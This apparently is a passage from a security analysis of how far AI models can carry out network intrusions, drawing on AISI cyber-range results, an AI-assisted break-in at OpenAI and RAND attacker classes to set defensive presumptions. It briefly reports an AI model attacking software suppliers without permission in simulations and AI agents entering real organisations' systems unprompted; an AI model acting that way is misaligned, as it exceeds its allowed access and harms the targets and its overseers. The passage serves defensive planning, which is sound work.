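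Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos version also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system simulation that no model had completed before.

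With ten attempts per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 11% to 60% for 3 successes and 31% to 83% for 6, so the apparent doubling between April and May could be partly luck. Progress over a longer period is much clearer. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks on single skills before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later.

The May figure seems to be the highest completion rate that AISI has published for "The Last Ones". A later AISI post, from 28 September, covers how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacks software suppliers without permission in simulations, not how often it can take over a network.

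The 6 in 10 figure can't replace the estimate for the second step because the simulation starts after the intruder has got in and, as AISI notes, has no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. Its designers also arranged the weaknesses into a sequence that leads to the end, so a complete route always exists, which may not be true of a real network.

The missing alerts matter most when an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. In a defended network, the first failure might get the model's account locked before it could make the other three attempts. An RVA is closer to the simulation in this respect, because an alarm has few consequences for the assessors.

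AI may affect the chain more by reducing the work each attempt takes than by raising the chance that it succeeds. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers, told CBS News that the OpenAI break-in would have taken him two to three months without Claude, but nobody can check his estimate. The timing of the attack is better evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 helped the team find the flaw but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the team broke in the next day.

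Restrictions on access to the models limit who benefits. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a later model, only by invitation to organisations doing defensive work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by July 2026.

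If the older gap applied to "The Last Ones", an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April result between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection, because open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer that plans its defences a year ahead should still allow for the possibility, since preparing too little would do much more harm than preparing too much.

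In 2026, AI agents also got into real organisations' systems, sometimes without a human telling them to, so these abilities aren't confined to simulations.

### What to presume about each class of attacker

A developer planning its defences has to decide what to assume about an attacker, which is a different question from what is most likely to happen. The table gives a reasonable assumption for each of RAND's five classes of attacker against a developer with ordinary corporate security, and shows how far the assessments support it.

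| Class | Presume that the attacker can | Support from the assessments |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | Obtain some staff passwords and use any system that needs only a password | Fair: the assessors used simple methods, but they were professionals |
| OC2, individual professionals | Get in, and take over a carelessly run identity system | Good: similar effort and similar methods |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Complete the first two steps, given several months | Good as a minimum for outsiders, none for insiders |
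| OC4, standard state operations | Complete the first two steps and find most ways around weak separation of the weights | Weak: shows that easy routes exist, not what a state can add |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | Complete all four steps unless the developer has built its defences against such an attacker | None beyond the easy routes |

AI is more likely to overturn the OC1 presumption than any of the others. Hacktron's costs were above an OC1 attacker's $1,000 budget but well within an OC2 attacker's $10,000, and the team needed days, while an OC2 attacker has weeks. Hacktron's team had three skilled people, so its result doesn't prove that a lone criminal could do the same. CISA's assessments alone would be weak evidence about AI developers, but Hacktron's result makes the OC2 presumption more plausible for them.

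Against attackers at OC3 and above, a developer should assume that the first two steps will succeed at some point and judge its security by the other two. Basic weaknesses probably haven't disappeared since the 2023 assessments. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (2026) concludes from work in 2025 that "basic attack vectors persist" as attackers adapt old techniques.

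The CISA exercise that most closely imitated a state operation was SILENTSHIELD, which ran for about eight months at a federal agency in 2023. CISA says three of those months were for technical collaboration. That left about five for imitating the attacker, less than half the time RAND allows for an OC4 operation. The team's goals were to compromise the domain and identify paths to other networks, so even this exercise mostly measured the early steps, and its results would be a minimum for what a state could do.
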